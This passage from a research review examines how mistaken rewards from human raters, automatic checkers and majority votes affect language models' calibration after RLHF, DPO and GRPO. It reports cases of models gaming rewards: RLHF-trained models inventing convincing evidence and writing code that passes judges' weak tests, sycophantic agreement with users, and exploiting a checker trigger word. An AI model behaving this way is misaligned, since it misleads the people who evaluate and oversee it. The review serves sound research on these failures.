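All five models broke this order by ranking direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. When the right answer began with an admission of doubt, the models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6%.

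Agreement with the user had a similar effect. Fein and colleagues selected questions that each reward model answered correctly without any hint, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then favored the wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time.

The researchers then tried to remove the bias against hedging from inside the models. They averaged the final-layer activations for hedged answers, subtracted the average for direct ones, and obtained a direction p of length 1. For each new answer, they subtracted the part of the activations h that lay along this direction:

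h_new = h − α · (p · h) · p

With α = 1, the subtraction removes that part completely. Every reward model then scored direct answers higher where its own ranking was right and hedged answers higher where its ranking was wrong. The reward models therefore contained some information about their own reliability, which the bias against hedging had masked.

Removing too much also destroyed useful information. In another test, Fein and colleagues labeled answers with low, medium or high confidence and measured whether the label a reward model scored highest tracked correctness. In one model, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 with α = 1, but fell to 0.01 with α = 1.5. In the model with the highest initial correlation, setting α to 1 lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13. The method couldn't remove the tendency to side with the user without also reducing agreement with users who were right.

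Fein and colleagues did not measure how much a language model picks up these biases when it trains on such rewards. Leng and colleagues did run that training.

### Calibration before and after preference training

The best-known early evidence comes from OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report. On a subset of MMLU, a broad academic exam, the pretrained model's probabilities for the answer options had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.007. After post-training, which included RLHF, the ECE rose to 0.074.

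It is unclear whether rater mistakes caused this tenfold rise, because OpenAI did not compare accurate raters with inaccurate ones, and reinforcement learning can make a model overconfident even when every reward is correct. The rise also does not show whether the model became worse at telling its correct answers from its wrong ones. Kadavath and colleagues had found that adjusting the temperature repaired most of the similar damage in their own models.

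Leng and colleagues studied the confidence that models state in words. They compared two models' answers to a set of common-sense questions before and after training with human preferences. The models gave a wide range of confidence scores before this training, but mostly gave scores near the top of the scale afterward.

The results of their main experiment were more mixed. They trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, and tested them on six sets of questions. They report that calibration worsened after ordinary RLHF. But when the 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered without reasoning first, ECE fell on four of the six sets, meaning its calibration improved on those sets.

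Higher accuracy probably explains much of the improvement in ECE. Llama's average accuracy over the six sets rose from 51% to 54%. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence, calculated from its published scores, was about 94% before training and 95% after. A model that is nearly always sure can lower its ECE just by being right more often.

### Two ways to change the reward

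Leng and colleagues proposed two repairs, neither of which needs verified answers:

- **PPO-M** changes the reward model. The researchers attached high and low confidence scores to the answers in existing comparisons. They then trained the reward model to favor high confidence on the answers that raters had preferred and low confidence on those that raters had rejected.
- **PPO-C** changes the reward calculation. It removes the confidence statement, scores the bare answer, and adjusts the result according to whether that score is above or below a running average.

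The adjustment in PPO-C uses the bare answer's reward r, the running average r̄ and the stated confidence c, on a scale from 0 to 1:

adjusted reward = r + 2 · (r − r̄) · (c − 0.5)

If the average reward is 1.0, an answer with a reward of 1.5 gets an adjusted reward of 1.9 when the model states 90% confidence and 1.1 when it states 10%. An answer with a reward of 0.5 gets 0.1 at 90% confidence and 0.9 at 10%. High confidence now raises the reward only when the answer scores above average.

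The table averages the published results for Llama over the six sets, again without reasoning before the answer.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 51% | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 54% | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| PPO-M | 54% | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| PPO-C | 54% | 0.33 | 0.54 |

Both repairs lowered ECE, so the models became less overconfident, but AUROC stayed close to chance, so they did not become clearly better at separating right answers from wrong ones. In the other model, PPO-M cut average ECE from 0.40 to 0.33, while AUROC fell from 0.54 to 0.52. Reasoning before answering sometimes helped. On grade-school math problems, that model's AUROC rose from 0.52 with ordinary RLHF to 0.60 with PPO-M.

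Leng and colleagues got better results when they added the PPO-M confidence terms to the DPO loss and continued training a finished 7-billion-parameter model. When the model reasoned before answering, its average ECE fell from 0.33 to 0.18 and its average AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.66. Training on the same data without the confidence terms gave an ECE of 0.24 and an AUROC of 0.61, so roughly half of the gain came from the extra data.

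Both fixes can still pass on rater mistakes. If raters preferred a fluent wrong answer, PPO-M trains the reward model to favor high confidence in it. PPO-C uses the original reward model to score the answer without its stated confidence, so an answer that scores well for bad reasons also earns a bonus for high confidence.

PPO-C also gives the model little reason to state moderate confidence. The adjusted reward is linear in the stated confidence c, so a model that expects an answer to score even slightly above average does best by stating 100%, and one that expects a score slightly below average does best by stating 0%. With a reward based on the Brier score, a model with a 60% chance of being right would do best by stating 60%.

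### When training makes errors harder for people to catch

Wen and colleagues studied whether training a model for human approval, which is sometimes mistaken, leads it to make mistakes that people are less likely to notice.

For the story questions, the model had to choose one of two answers and argue for it. One reward model was trained on people's verdicts on such arguments, and another on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. For programming, the reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests for its problem and 0 otherwise. The researchers chose this rule because their human judges also relied on a few simple tests.

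Wen and colleagues' main measure was the false-positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that people accepted as correct. They computed it on questions the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

| Task and reward | False positives before RLHF | After RLHF | Increase, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY (stories), task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 |
| QuALITY (stories), general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 |
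| APPS (programming), simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 |

Human judges' approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, while the models' accuracy barely improved. In the story task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. In the programming task, it wrote tangled code that passed the judges' own tests but failed the full test set.

These figures measure people's ability to detect errors, not the model's. Wen and colleagues did not ask the model how confident it was or whether its answers were right. A model could mislead people more often whether or not its own probabilities still separated right answers from wrong ones, so the false-positive rate doesn't measure whether the model kept that ability.

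The researchers came closest to looking inside the model when they tested a probe. The original version had learned its direction from two sentences, in which an AI answered yes or no when asked whether it was helpful. That method had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code. On the RLHF model, even an improved version did little better than guessing. A direction learned from such sentences may have nothing to do with correctness, so the failure is weak evidence that the model had lost the ability to recognize its errors.

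The training setup also raises serious doubts. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut the stories down to a few hundred tokens. For 86% to 88% of the questions, the remaining text was not enough to determine the answer. The reward models were given none of the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check it.

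Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, giving both models the full story. They also used a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and it no longer fell as the reward rose.

When they used the shortened stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance. But the reward still didn't rise at the expense of accuracy, so the missing text alone does not explain the original pattern. They did not repeat the human study, the task-specific reward or the programming experiment, although they found that the code had also cut short about a third of the programming problems.

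The original paper's first author defended the missing text as part of the design, because human judges in an earlier study had also lacked the full story. Chandna and colleagues replied that those judges had other help in deciding which argument was right. The original paper did not mention the restriction.

The dispute makes the result narrower but still informative. When a reward model never sees the story, its labels depend on how an argument sounds and hardly at all on whether it is true, which is an extreme form of consistent label error. Training on those labels made the arguments more persuasive. Wen and colleagues also trained models on verified correctness, and those models' wrong outputs misled people far less often. Both comparisons suggest that the harm depends on how well the reward correlates with correctness, and that ordinary RLHF with well-informed raters would cause less.

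### Rewarding agreement with wrong answers

*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) measured a model's confidence after rewarding it for agreeing with wrong answers. The model was Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, and it was trained with a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt. Each prompt contained a planted wrong answer. The model earned 1 point for agreeing with it, lost 1 for contradicting it and earned 0.2 for hedging. A separate reward gave up to 0.5 points for words that expressed certainty.

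For comparison, Sahoo left one copy of the model untouched and fine-tuned another on 3,000 trivia questions with correct answers. All three copies then answered the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, with no planted answers. Sahoo measured confidence as the probability the model gave to the option it chose.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | 95% interval for ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 55.6% | 0.097 | 0.075–0.126 |
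| Fine-tuned on correct answers | 53.9% | 0.099 | 0.081–0.130 |
| Rewarded for agreeing with errors | 54.9% | 0.103 | 0.082–0.135 |

The rise from 0.097 to 0.103 is not statistically significant (p = 0.38) and is much smaller than the collapse named in the title. But the intervals are wide enough that the test could have missed a change of two or three points, so it does not show that such rewards are harmless.

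Sahoo also fitted a correction on 200 questions and applied it to the other 800. The ECE of the model rewarded for errors fell to 0.042, compared with 0.037 for the fine-tuned copy and 0.060 for the untouched model. Sahoo interprets the gap between the first two as lasting damage from the reward, but this is hard to support because the untouched model had the highest ECE of the three.

The training may have been too weak to test the idea. The model corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts before training began, and the penalty for moving away from its starting point limited how much it could change. The test also measured only the probabilities of answer options, which could stay the same even if the model learned to sound certain in conversation, as the reward encouraged.

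A stronger version of Sahoo's experiment would need another copy of the model, trained with the same reinforcement learning method but rewarded for correct answers. Sahoo's comparison copy learned by imitation, and Xie and colleagues found that the training method alone can change calibration. A repeat should also report AUROC and include prompts in which a user suggests a wrong answer, since this reward would be most likely to do harm there.

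### Losses that allow for mistaken choices

Researchers have put much more work into keeping rater mistakes from lowering the quality of answers. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), a DPO model trained with 10% of the choices reversed at random won 45.9% of comparisons against one trained on clean choices. With 30% reversed, the win rate was 34.5%.

One family of methods corrects the loss for a known error rate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the formula for robust DPO. Let L be the loss for the recorded choice, L_rev the loss for the opposite choice, and e the error rate:

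L_robust = ((1 − e) · L − e · L_rev) / (1 − 2e)

At an error rate of 25%, this is 1.5 · L − 0.5 · L_rev. The recorded choice is correct three times out of four. The fourth time it is reversed, which swaps the two losses. If L now stands for the loss on the correct choice, the average is 0.75 × (1.5 · L − 0.5 · L_rev) + 0.25 × (1.5 · L_rev − 0.5 · L). The L_rev terms cancel, leaving exactly L. With enough data, training on the noisy choices with this formula therefore minimizes the same loss as ordinary training on clean ones.

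Wang and colleagues invert the flattening of the reward itself. Their correction uses the odds of a preference and the ratio a = e / (1 − e):

clean odds = (noisy odds − a) / (1 − a · noisy odds)

In the earlier example, mistakes turned a 90% preference into 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. With a = 1/3, the formula returns the original odds of 9 to 1, or 90%. Wang and colleagues build this correction into the losses for reward models and for DPO. After they reversed 40% of the choices in a dialogue dataset, ordinary DPO produced a 3-billion-parameter model that beat its starting version in 69.8% of comparisons. The corrected loss raised this to 85.6%.

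Other methods estimate which choices are wrong. Cao and colleagues assign each rater k a reliability η_k, the share of that rater's choices that are correct. If the current model gives the recorded choice a probability P, the estimated chance that the choice is correct is:

w = P · η_k / (P · η_k + (1 − P) · (1 − η_k))

Suppose a rater is right 75% of the time. If the model gives the rater's recorded choice a probability of 0.9, w is 0.96, and the choice counts almost fully. If the model gives it 0.2, w is 0.43, and training leans slightly toward the opposite answer. The method then sets each rater's reliability to the average w of their choices and repeats the process.

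Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, add the possibility that neither answer is clearly better. Their method weighs whether each choice is correct, reversed or close to a tie, and for near-ties it discourages a strong preference for either answer. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it beat ordinary DPO on all seven benchmarks. Cao and colleagues' method did worse than ordinary DPO on six of the same seven, so gains from these methods don't always carry over to new settings.

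These corrections work better for scattered mistakes than for mistakes that most raters make. If most raters prefer confident wrong answers, the model learns to predict those choices and assigns them a high probability. Cao and colleagues' formula then treats the choices as correct, so it rates the biased raters as reliable and a rater who keeps choosing the hedged, accurate answer as unreliable. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) comes closer to handling shared mistakes by letting the chance of a mistake depend on features of the answers, such as length. Such a method could in principle include confident wording as a feature, but would still need evidence that the majority was wrong.

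The main results from this work provide little evidence about whether models can recognize their own mistakes. Wang and colleagues report the win rate, which is how often a judge, GPT-5, preferred the trained model's answers, and give no calibration error in their main experiments. The main results of *RE-PO* and *PLC-DPO* are also win rates, while *When Human Preferences Flip* reports how accurately a model predicts preferences. Human and AI judges share several biases, as *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* notes, so a higher win rate could come partly from more confident wording.

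The word "calibrated" is misleading here. Wang and colleagues prove that their loss is "classification-calibrated", meaning that minimizing it leads to the best possible choice between two answers. It does not mean that the resulting probabilities match how often the choices are right. The "calibrated margin" in *PLC-DPO* is a rescaled preference score, not a measure of correctness.

Correcting for rater mistakes could itself make a reward model overconfident. Wang and colleagues recommend setting the assumed error rate high enough to cover the worst case, because their theory assumes that one answer is always truly better. Suppose that 60% of careful raters prefer one answer and 40% prefer the other, purely as a matter of taste. If a developer assumes an error rate of 40%, the loss treats all the minority votes as mistakes and pushes the model's preference probability for the majority answer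 toward 100%, even though careful raters disagree.

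## Wrong rewards from automatic checkers and from the model's own answers

An answer's confident tone can influence human raters but usually doesn't affect automatic checkers. Checkers still make mistakes, though, and so do models that label their own answers. The harm from these wrong rewards should be measured against a model trained the same way with correct rewards, because that model can become overconfident too.

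### Overconfidence from correct rewards

Suppose a model can't tell certain questions apart. The answer to 60% of them is A, and the answer to the rest is B. Supervised training on the correct answers teaches the model to give A a probability of 0.6, which is perfectly calibrated. Reinforcement learning instead pays 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model answers A with probability p, its average reward is:

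0.6 · p + 0.4 · (1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2 · p

This increases up to p = 1, so the best policy is to answer A every time. The model's confidence in A rises from 60% to 100%, but A is still right only 60% of the time.

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) observed a similar rise in practice. They trained Qwen3-8B on math problems with GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. On a hard math competition, the model's average confidence, computed from its token probabilities, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its confidence also varied less from answer to answer.

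Higher accuracy can lower ECE by itself, so Ma and colleagues also used a version that counts only groups of answers whose confidence exceeds their accuracy. This measure of overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362, even though the model reasoned more accurately. The answer checker probably made a few mistakes, so the experiment only approximates the control case.

The researchers expect this certainty to carry over to new questions. A small change to a question may change the right answer but barely affect the model's probabilities, so the model remains certain of an answer that is now wrong.

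Rising accuracy also complicates Xie and colleagues' comparison of training methods on identical data. The table gives averages over seven tasks.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

According to the paper's abstract, GRPO and DPO made the model's confidence less reliable, but average calibration error (ECE) fell with both methods, and only DPO lowered average AUROC. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so much of the damage may have occurred before the experiment began. The comparison is stronger evidence that fine-tuning can repair calibration than that reinforcement learning harms it.

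Xie and colleagues also showed why extreme confidence is a practical problem. They let the model look up documents whenever its confidence in a trivia answer fell below a threshold. Before fine-tuning, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions it looked up only from 25% to 31%, because few answers had intermediate confidence. After fine-tuning, the same change raised the share from 2% to 84%, so an engineer could use the threshold to set how cautious the system should be.

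Adding a reward for calibration improves calibration but can lower accuracy. Right answers tend to have higher confidence, so training that favors them also raises the model's confidence, while calibrating an overconfident model requires lowering it. Assuming this tendency, Ma and colleagues proved that the two goals conflict when a model is overconfident. Two existing methods that combine the goals, one of which adds a Brier score to the reward, improved calibration but had lower accuracy than ordinary GRPO.

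Their own method has the model state its confidence after its reasoning, and trains the two on separate rewards. Across five math benchmarks, it matched GRPO's accuracy and had an average ECE of 0.128, compared with 0.435 for the original model. The target for the stated confidence depends partly on how many of the model's attempts the checker accepts, so a faulty checker would also distort that target.

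Wrong rewards therefore can't take all the blame for overconfidence after reinforcement learning.

### Two error rates and one index

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty rewards. Checkers that compare answers by fixed rules err mostly by rejecting correct ones, for example when a model writes "0.5" and the key has "1/2". Human-written test suites more often err by accepting wrong programs, because they test too few cases.

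The false-positive rate (FP) is the share of wrong answers that a checker accepts, and the false-negative rate (FN) is the share of right answers that it rejects. Youden's index combines them:

J = 1 − FP − FN

J also equals the acceptance rate for right answers minus the acceptance rate for wrong answers. It is 1 for a perfect checker, 0 for one that accepts both equally often, and negative for one that accepts wrong answers more often.

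Suppose a test suite passes 90% of correct programs and 30% of incorrect ones. The false positive rate (FP) is 0.3, the false negative rate (FN) is 0.1, and J, which is 1 − FP − FN, is 0.6. If a model writes 100 programs and half are correct, 45 correct and 15 incorrect programs pass, so a quarter of the rewards go to incorrect programs. The average reward is 0.6. Correct programs average 0.3 more than that, and incorrect ones 0.3 less. With a perfect checker, both differences would be 0.5, so the checker's errors shrink the training signal to 60% of the size it would otherwise have, a fraction equal to J.

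Gupta and Joshi report the following error rates, which determine J. The first two checkers graded answers to the same math benchmark, but the third was tested on other data.

| Checker | FP | FN | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based answer matcher | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language model as judge | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| Math reward model | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |

These errors affect confidence directly when a model learns to predict the checker's verdict. If an answer has a probability p of being right, its probability of passing is:

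P(pass) = FP + J · p

In the test-suite example, a program with a 95% chance of being correct has an 87% chance of passing, and one with a 10% chance of being correct has a 36% chance of passing. A model that learned these pass rates would be underconfident about its best programs and badly overconfident about its worst, but it would still rank them correctly. Random label errors compress classifiers' confidence in the same way. This pattern holds only if a program's chance of a wrong verdict depends solely on whether the program is correct.

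### Slower learning and reversed learning

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, asked whether a faulty checker only slows training or changes where it ends. They treated the model's possible solutions to a question as competitors for probability. In the simplest version, with one right and one wrong solution, the probability w of the wrong solution changes at this rate:

dw/dt = −η · (J / σ) · w² · (1 − w)²

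η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of change. When J is above 0, training eliminates the wrong solution. When J is 0, training has no systematic effect, and when J is below 0, the wrong solution becomes dominant. At J = 0.5, training takes roughly twice as long as with a perfect checker but reaches the same result.

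The equation also implies that training can't help with a question the model always gets wrong. When w = 1, the rate of change is zero because the model never produces a right solution to reinforce.

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python programs and adding artificial errors to the rewards. Accuracy on new problems rose when J was above 0 and fell when it was below 0. They measured only accuracy, but their theory also implies a change in confidence, because when several solutions are correct, the model eventually concentrates its probability on the one that was most likely at the start.

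Ma and colleagues claim that a model trained on correct rewards must put all its probability on one solution, but a model that divides its probability among several correct solutions earns the same reward. Rad and colleagues' equations explain why GRPO would still concentrate the probability on one. When J is below 0, the equations predict that it concentrates on a single wrong solution instead. The model would be almost certain in either case, so its confidence would not indicate which kind of checker was used in training.

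Gupta and Joshi describe limits to the claim that noise affects only the speed of learning. Developers often penalize a model for moving away from its starting point, which makes training settle at a mixture of right and wrong solutions that depends on J. A fixed training budget can also turn slow learning into lower final accuracy. Accuracy also depends on the kind of error. In Rad and colleagues' experiments, it reached 20.8% without errors. At J = 0.3, it reached 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives.

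Models also differ in how much noise they tolerate. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which a Qwen model reached 76% accuracy with correct rewards and 72% when the rewards for 40% of its questions were reversed. A Llama model of similar size collapsed when only 30% were reversed, although J was still 0.4.

Memorization may explain part of the difference. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) varied the share of training questions that had wrong answer keys. A Llama model's accuracy on new math problems fell when at least half the keys were wrong, but its training reward was almost the same at every error rate. It had apparently memorized the wrong answers that earned rewards, much as image classifiers fit wrong labels.

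Llama models also maximized their rewards sooner than Qwen models when trained on only eight problems, and their reasoning steps often did not support the rewarded answers. Rahman and colleagues assessed accuracy and reasoning but not confidence, so it is unclear whether the Llama model was as sure of its memorized wrong answers as of its right ones.

### A test suite that repeats its mistakes

Rad and colleagues' theory assumes that errors are random and independent, but real test suites usually give the same program the same verdict every time. If a checker accepts wrong programs at random 15% of the time, any particular wrong program passes about 15 times in 100, and training discourages it. If a checker instead always accepts the same 15% of wrong programs, those programs pass every time, and the reward can't distinguish them from correct ones.

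Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested the effect of repeated errors in a preregistered experiment, with the main analyses and thresholds fixed before the data came in. Zhang trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on the same 250 tasks. One copy was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing a separate set of about 105 tests per task. Zhang repeated each run five times and scored both versions on 292 new tasks with the larger test sets.

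The model trained with the original tests received 8.37 percentage points more reward during training but was only 0.20 points less accurate on new tasks. The upper confidence limit for that drop in accuracy was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set in advance. Both trained models improved on the starting model, so the small difference doesn't mean that training failed in both.

The extra tests were also sometimes wrong. Zhang audited all 2,821 programs that had earned a reward from the original tests but failed the extra ones. About 48% were definitely wrong. Some of the rest failed because a test was faulty, an input violated the task, or the program hit a time limit. Treating the extra tests as perfect would therefore roughly double the count of wrong programs.

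False positives were concentrated in certain tasks, and Zhang could identify those tasks before training by sampling 16 programs per task from the untrained model. On the flagged tasks, 46% of the rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2% on the others. The overall share of false positives barely changed during training, and it did not grow in longer runs with two other models. The untrained models had already produced many of the same wrong outputs, so the faulty rewards seem to have preserved existing mistakes more than they taught new ones.

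Rad and colleagues' theory predicts that wrong solutions will disappear with a suite like this one, because J is above 0 on average. But the suite accepts some wrong programs every time, which an average over all programs doesn't show. In those cases, the reward doesn't favor the correct solution over the wrong one.

Zhang mainly measured accuracy but also ran one test related to confidence. In the two other models, training did not detectably raise the probability of rewarded wrong programs more than that of rewarded correct programs of similar length. The test doesn't establish whether the models' confidence could separate wrong programs from correct ones, because both probabilities could rise equally whether that confidence separated them well or not at all.

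Zhang also asked two much stronger models to identify errors in their own code. DeepSeek-V4-Pro distinguished its wrong programs that passed the tests from its correct ones with an AUROC of 0.62, and MiMo-v2.5-Pro reached 0.64. They had scored 0.89 and 0.79 on code from the small trained model. Each model did about as badly on the other's code as on its own, so the difficulty probably has more to do with the programs than with judging one's own work. Neither model had been through the leaky training, but their low scores are still a reason not to count on self-verification to catch errors that tests miss.

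A checker's repeated errors do far more damage when the model can trigger them at will. In one of several experiments that Gupta and Joshi describe, Egashira and colleagues used a checker that accepted wrong answers containing the word "python". Accuracy on arithmetic tasks fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% after training with a correct checker. When a similar trigger worked only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it. A wrong rule in the reward can therefore come to control a model's behavior, as false rules in training text can, but only if the model finds the rule and gains enough from following it.

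### When the majority vote is wrong

Some methods use no answer keys or tests. The model answers a question many times, its most common answer becomes the label, and training rewards every attempt that matches it. This works better than you would expect from the quality of the labels. Gupta and Joshi report a case where only 37% of the majority labels were correct at the start of training, but 92% of the individual rewards were correct.

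The difference arises because wrong answers are often scattered. Suppose that 6 of 64 attempts give the same wrong answer, 3 give the right one, and 55 give various other wrong answers. The most common answer becomes the label, so the 6 attempts are wrongly rewarded and the 3 right ones get no reward. But the other 55 also get no reward, which is correct, so 86% of the rewards are right.

The remaining errors can also cancel across questions. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, examined the gradient, the combined push that a batch of questions gives to the model's weights. If B pushes each have length s, and ρ is their average pairwise alignment, the length of their sum is:

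s · √(B · (1 + (B − 1) · ρ))

Suppose the correct labels for 256 questions would each give a push of length 1, and the pushes have an average alignment of 0.02 with each other. Their sum has a length of about 40. If 64 of the questions have wrong labels that add errors of length 1 in unrelated directions, the errors sum to a length of about 8. If all 64 errors pointed the same way, their sum would have a length of 64 and exceed the correct signal.

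Wilson and colleagues measured these alignments in a 4-billion-parameter model. The pushes from correct labels had an average alignment of 0.022 on questions where the majority was right and 0.007 where it was wrong. The errors from majority voting had almost no alignment, about as little as random rewards. In the first training batch, 76 questions had a wrong majority label. The combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them, because the other questions in the batch affected the model far more than the question's own wrong label did.

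They also compared random errors with errors that follow a rule. When they reversed about 20% of the correct rewards at random in a smaller model, the expected update still pointed in the right direction. They then reversed the same share by length, rejecting the longest correct responses and accepting the shortest incorrect ones. The cosine similarity between the resulting update and the correct one fell to 0.29. At 31%, it turned negative, so training would have started to undo what the model learns from correct rewards.

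Updates in the right direction can still produce a different final model than training with correct rewards would. Before training, the majority answer of the 4-billion-parameter model was right on 75% of test problems. After 20 steps, it was right on 77% with majority-vote rewards and 85% with correct rewards. The errors from successive steps also accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

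The study's closest proxy for confidence is how often individual answers agreed with the majority. In the run with majority-vote rewards, the gap between this agreement and accuracy grew from 0.09 to 0.15. With correct rewards, it stayed between 0.09 and 0.10. Both runs used the same questions and started from the same model, so this is direct evidence that wrong rewards can make agreement a less reliable sign of correctness. However, the runs covered only one model, and Wilson and colleagues did not report AUROC or test self-verification.

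### How a popular mistake reinforces itself

Cancellation works less well when a model trains repeatedly on a small set of questions. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) describes how a wrong answer's lead can then grow. Suppose 24 of 64 attempts give the same wrong answer, 20 give the right answer, and the rest are scattered. Training rewards the 24 attempts and makes the right answer less likely, so the wrong answer wins the next vote by a wider margin.

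If the cycle runs to its end, agreement on the wrong answer rises from 38% to 100% while accuracy falls from 31% to 0%. Training removes both the correct answers and the disagreement that was a useful sign that the model was unsure.

Liao and colleagues' results are compatible with those of Wilson and colleagues, who studied a short training run on large batches of varied questions. Wilson and colleagues expect majority voting to fail when one misconception affects many questions, or when a model trains on the same questions repeatedly until its errors accumulate.

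Longer experiments do end badly. Gupta and Joshi describe one majority-vote run in which the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within 260 steps, and another in which the accuracy of the model's attempts fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. The training reward kept rising in both, so a developer who watched only the reward would have missed the decline.

To break the cycle, Liao and colleagues had a language model turn each attempt's calculations into a short program and run it. Attempts that matched the program's result got extra votes. On a hard math competition, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 20.8% accuracy with this method, compared with 15.8% with ordinary voting. The main results concern accuracy, so they don't show whether the outside evidence also kept the model's confidence a useful sign of which answers were right.

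### Five rounds of self-training

Self-training doesn't always use a vote. In the five-round experiment by Sumit and colleagues, the model trained on all its own answers to the same 3,000 trivia questions, right or wrong.

The model's confidence ended up too high when measured with the temperature that had calibrated the original model, and errors among the most confident fifth of answers rose by half. But AUROC fell only from 0.711 to 0.704, a difference that could be due to chance.

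Self-training mostly shifted the model's temperature, but it also worsened the ranking among the most confident answers, where a user would rely on it most. Average precision, which emphasizes the top of the ranking, fell from 0.782 to 0.741, and the drop was statistically significant in each of three runs. AUROC doesn't show this damage clearly because it gives equal weight to every pair of one right and one wrong answer.

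Training on one's own answers need not make a model more confident. Suppose a model gives answer A with probability 0.7 and answer B with probability 0.3. Training on an A pushes the probability of A up in proportion to the remaining gap, 0.3, and training on a B pushes it down in proportion to 0.7. On average, the pushes cancel:

0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0

The same is true for any number of answers. If p(y) is the probability of answer y, the average gradient of the log-probability is:

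Σ p(y) · ∇ log p(y) = Σ ∇p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = ∇1 = 0

The probabilities always sum to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. Individual samples still move the model, but not in any consistent direction. Majority voting does move it in a consistent direction, because it rewards only the most common answer.

Sumit and colleagues traced the rise in confidence to two common choices that upset the balance. First, they trained the model on each sampled answer twice. The second pass pulled the model further toward the same answer instead of toward a new one sampled from its updated probabilities. Second, they used top-p sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. When one token has a probability of 0.96, the model always picks it, so training raises that token's probability and never lowers it. This applied to 73% of the generated tokens at the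 start and 90% after five rounds, because a more confident model more often gives a single token at least 95% of the probability.

The table shows the effects of changing these choices. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability, so a model that keeps 100% of its entropy has not become more certain of its answers.

| Training in each round | Entropy kept per round | Confidence minus accuracy after five rounds, in points |
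|---|---|---|
| Standard: two passes, top-p sampling | 80% | +4.9 |
| Two passes, full sampling (one run) | 86% | +2.6 |
| Two passes on a random half of the answers | 88% | −0.3 |
| One pass, top-p sampling | 94% | −1.7 |
| One pass, full sampling (one run) | 100% | −7.3 |
| Two passes on the most confident half (one run) | 83% | +4.6 |

Repetition caused most of the loss of entropy, and top-p sampling caused the rest. Training on half the answers twice lost more entropy than training on all of them once, even though both took the same number of steps, so the number of steps doesn't fully explain the loss. With one pass and full sampling, entropy stayed flat, as the equation predicts. But that model became underconfident on the multiple-choice test, so stable confidence in generated text does not guarantee stable confidence elsewhere.

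The bottom row tests a simple form of self-verification, in which the model keeps only the answers it is surest of. Training on those answers left confidence 4.9 points higher relative to accuracy than training on a random half did. The filter selects answers the model already favors, whether or not they are right. Sumit and colleagues ran this test only once and regard the result as a warning.

Their experiment also roughly tested whether the wrong labels themselves caused the damage. When they replaced half of the model's answers with correct ones from the dataset, AUROC after five rounds was 0.720, not significantly better than the 0.704 without the replacement. Confidence fell to 19 points below accuracy. The correct answers therefore changed the model's overall confidence far more than its ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. The comparison is imperfect because the dataset's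 answers may also differ in style from the model's own.

The researchers corrected the temperature shift without labels by choosing, in each round, the temperature that restored the average entropy of the calibrated starting model. In all but one variant of the experiment, the resulting ECE was within 0.010 of what they could achieve with correct labels. To improve ranking, they used a focal loss, which gives less weight to tokens that the model already predicts confidently. This raised AUROC to 0.742 but made the model underconfident, and adjusting the temperature corrected most of the underconfidence.

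*Beyond Accuracy* (2025), an earlier paper, also measured calibration during self-improvement. According to Sumit and colleagues, it found that repeated self-improvement can make language models increasingly overconfident, and that recalibration removes most of the added calibration error. It compared recalibrating before self-improvement, after it, and at every step. Unlike the newer experiment, it did not separate a shift in temperature from a loss of discrimination.

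### When a model approves everything

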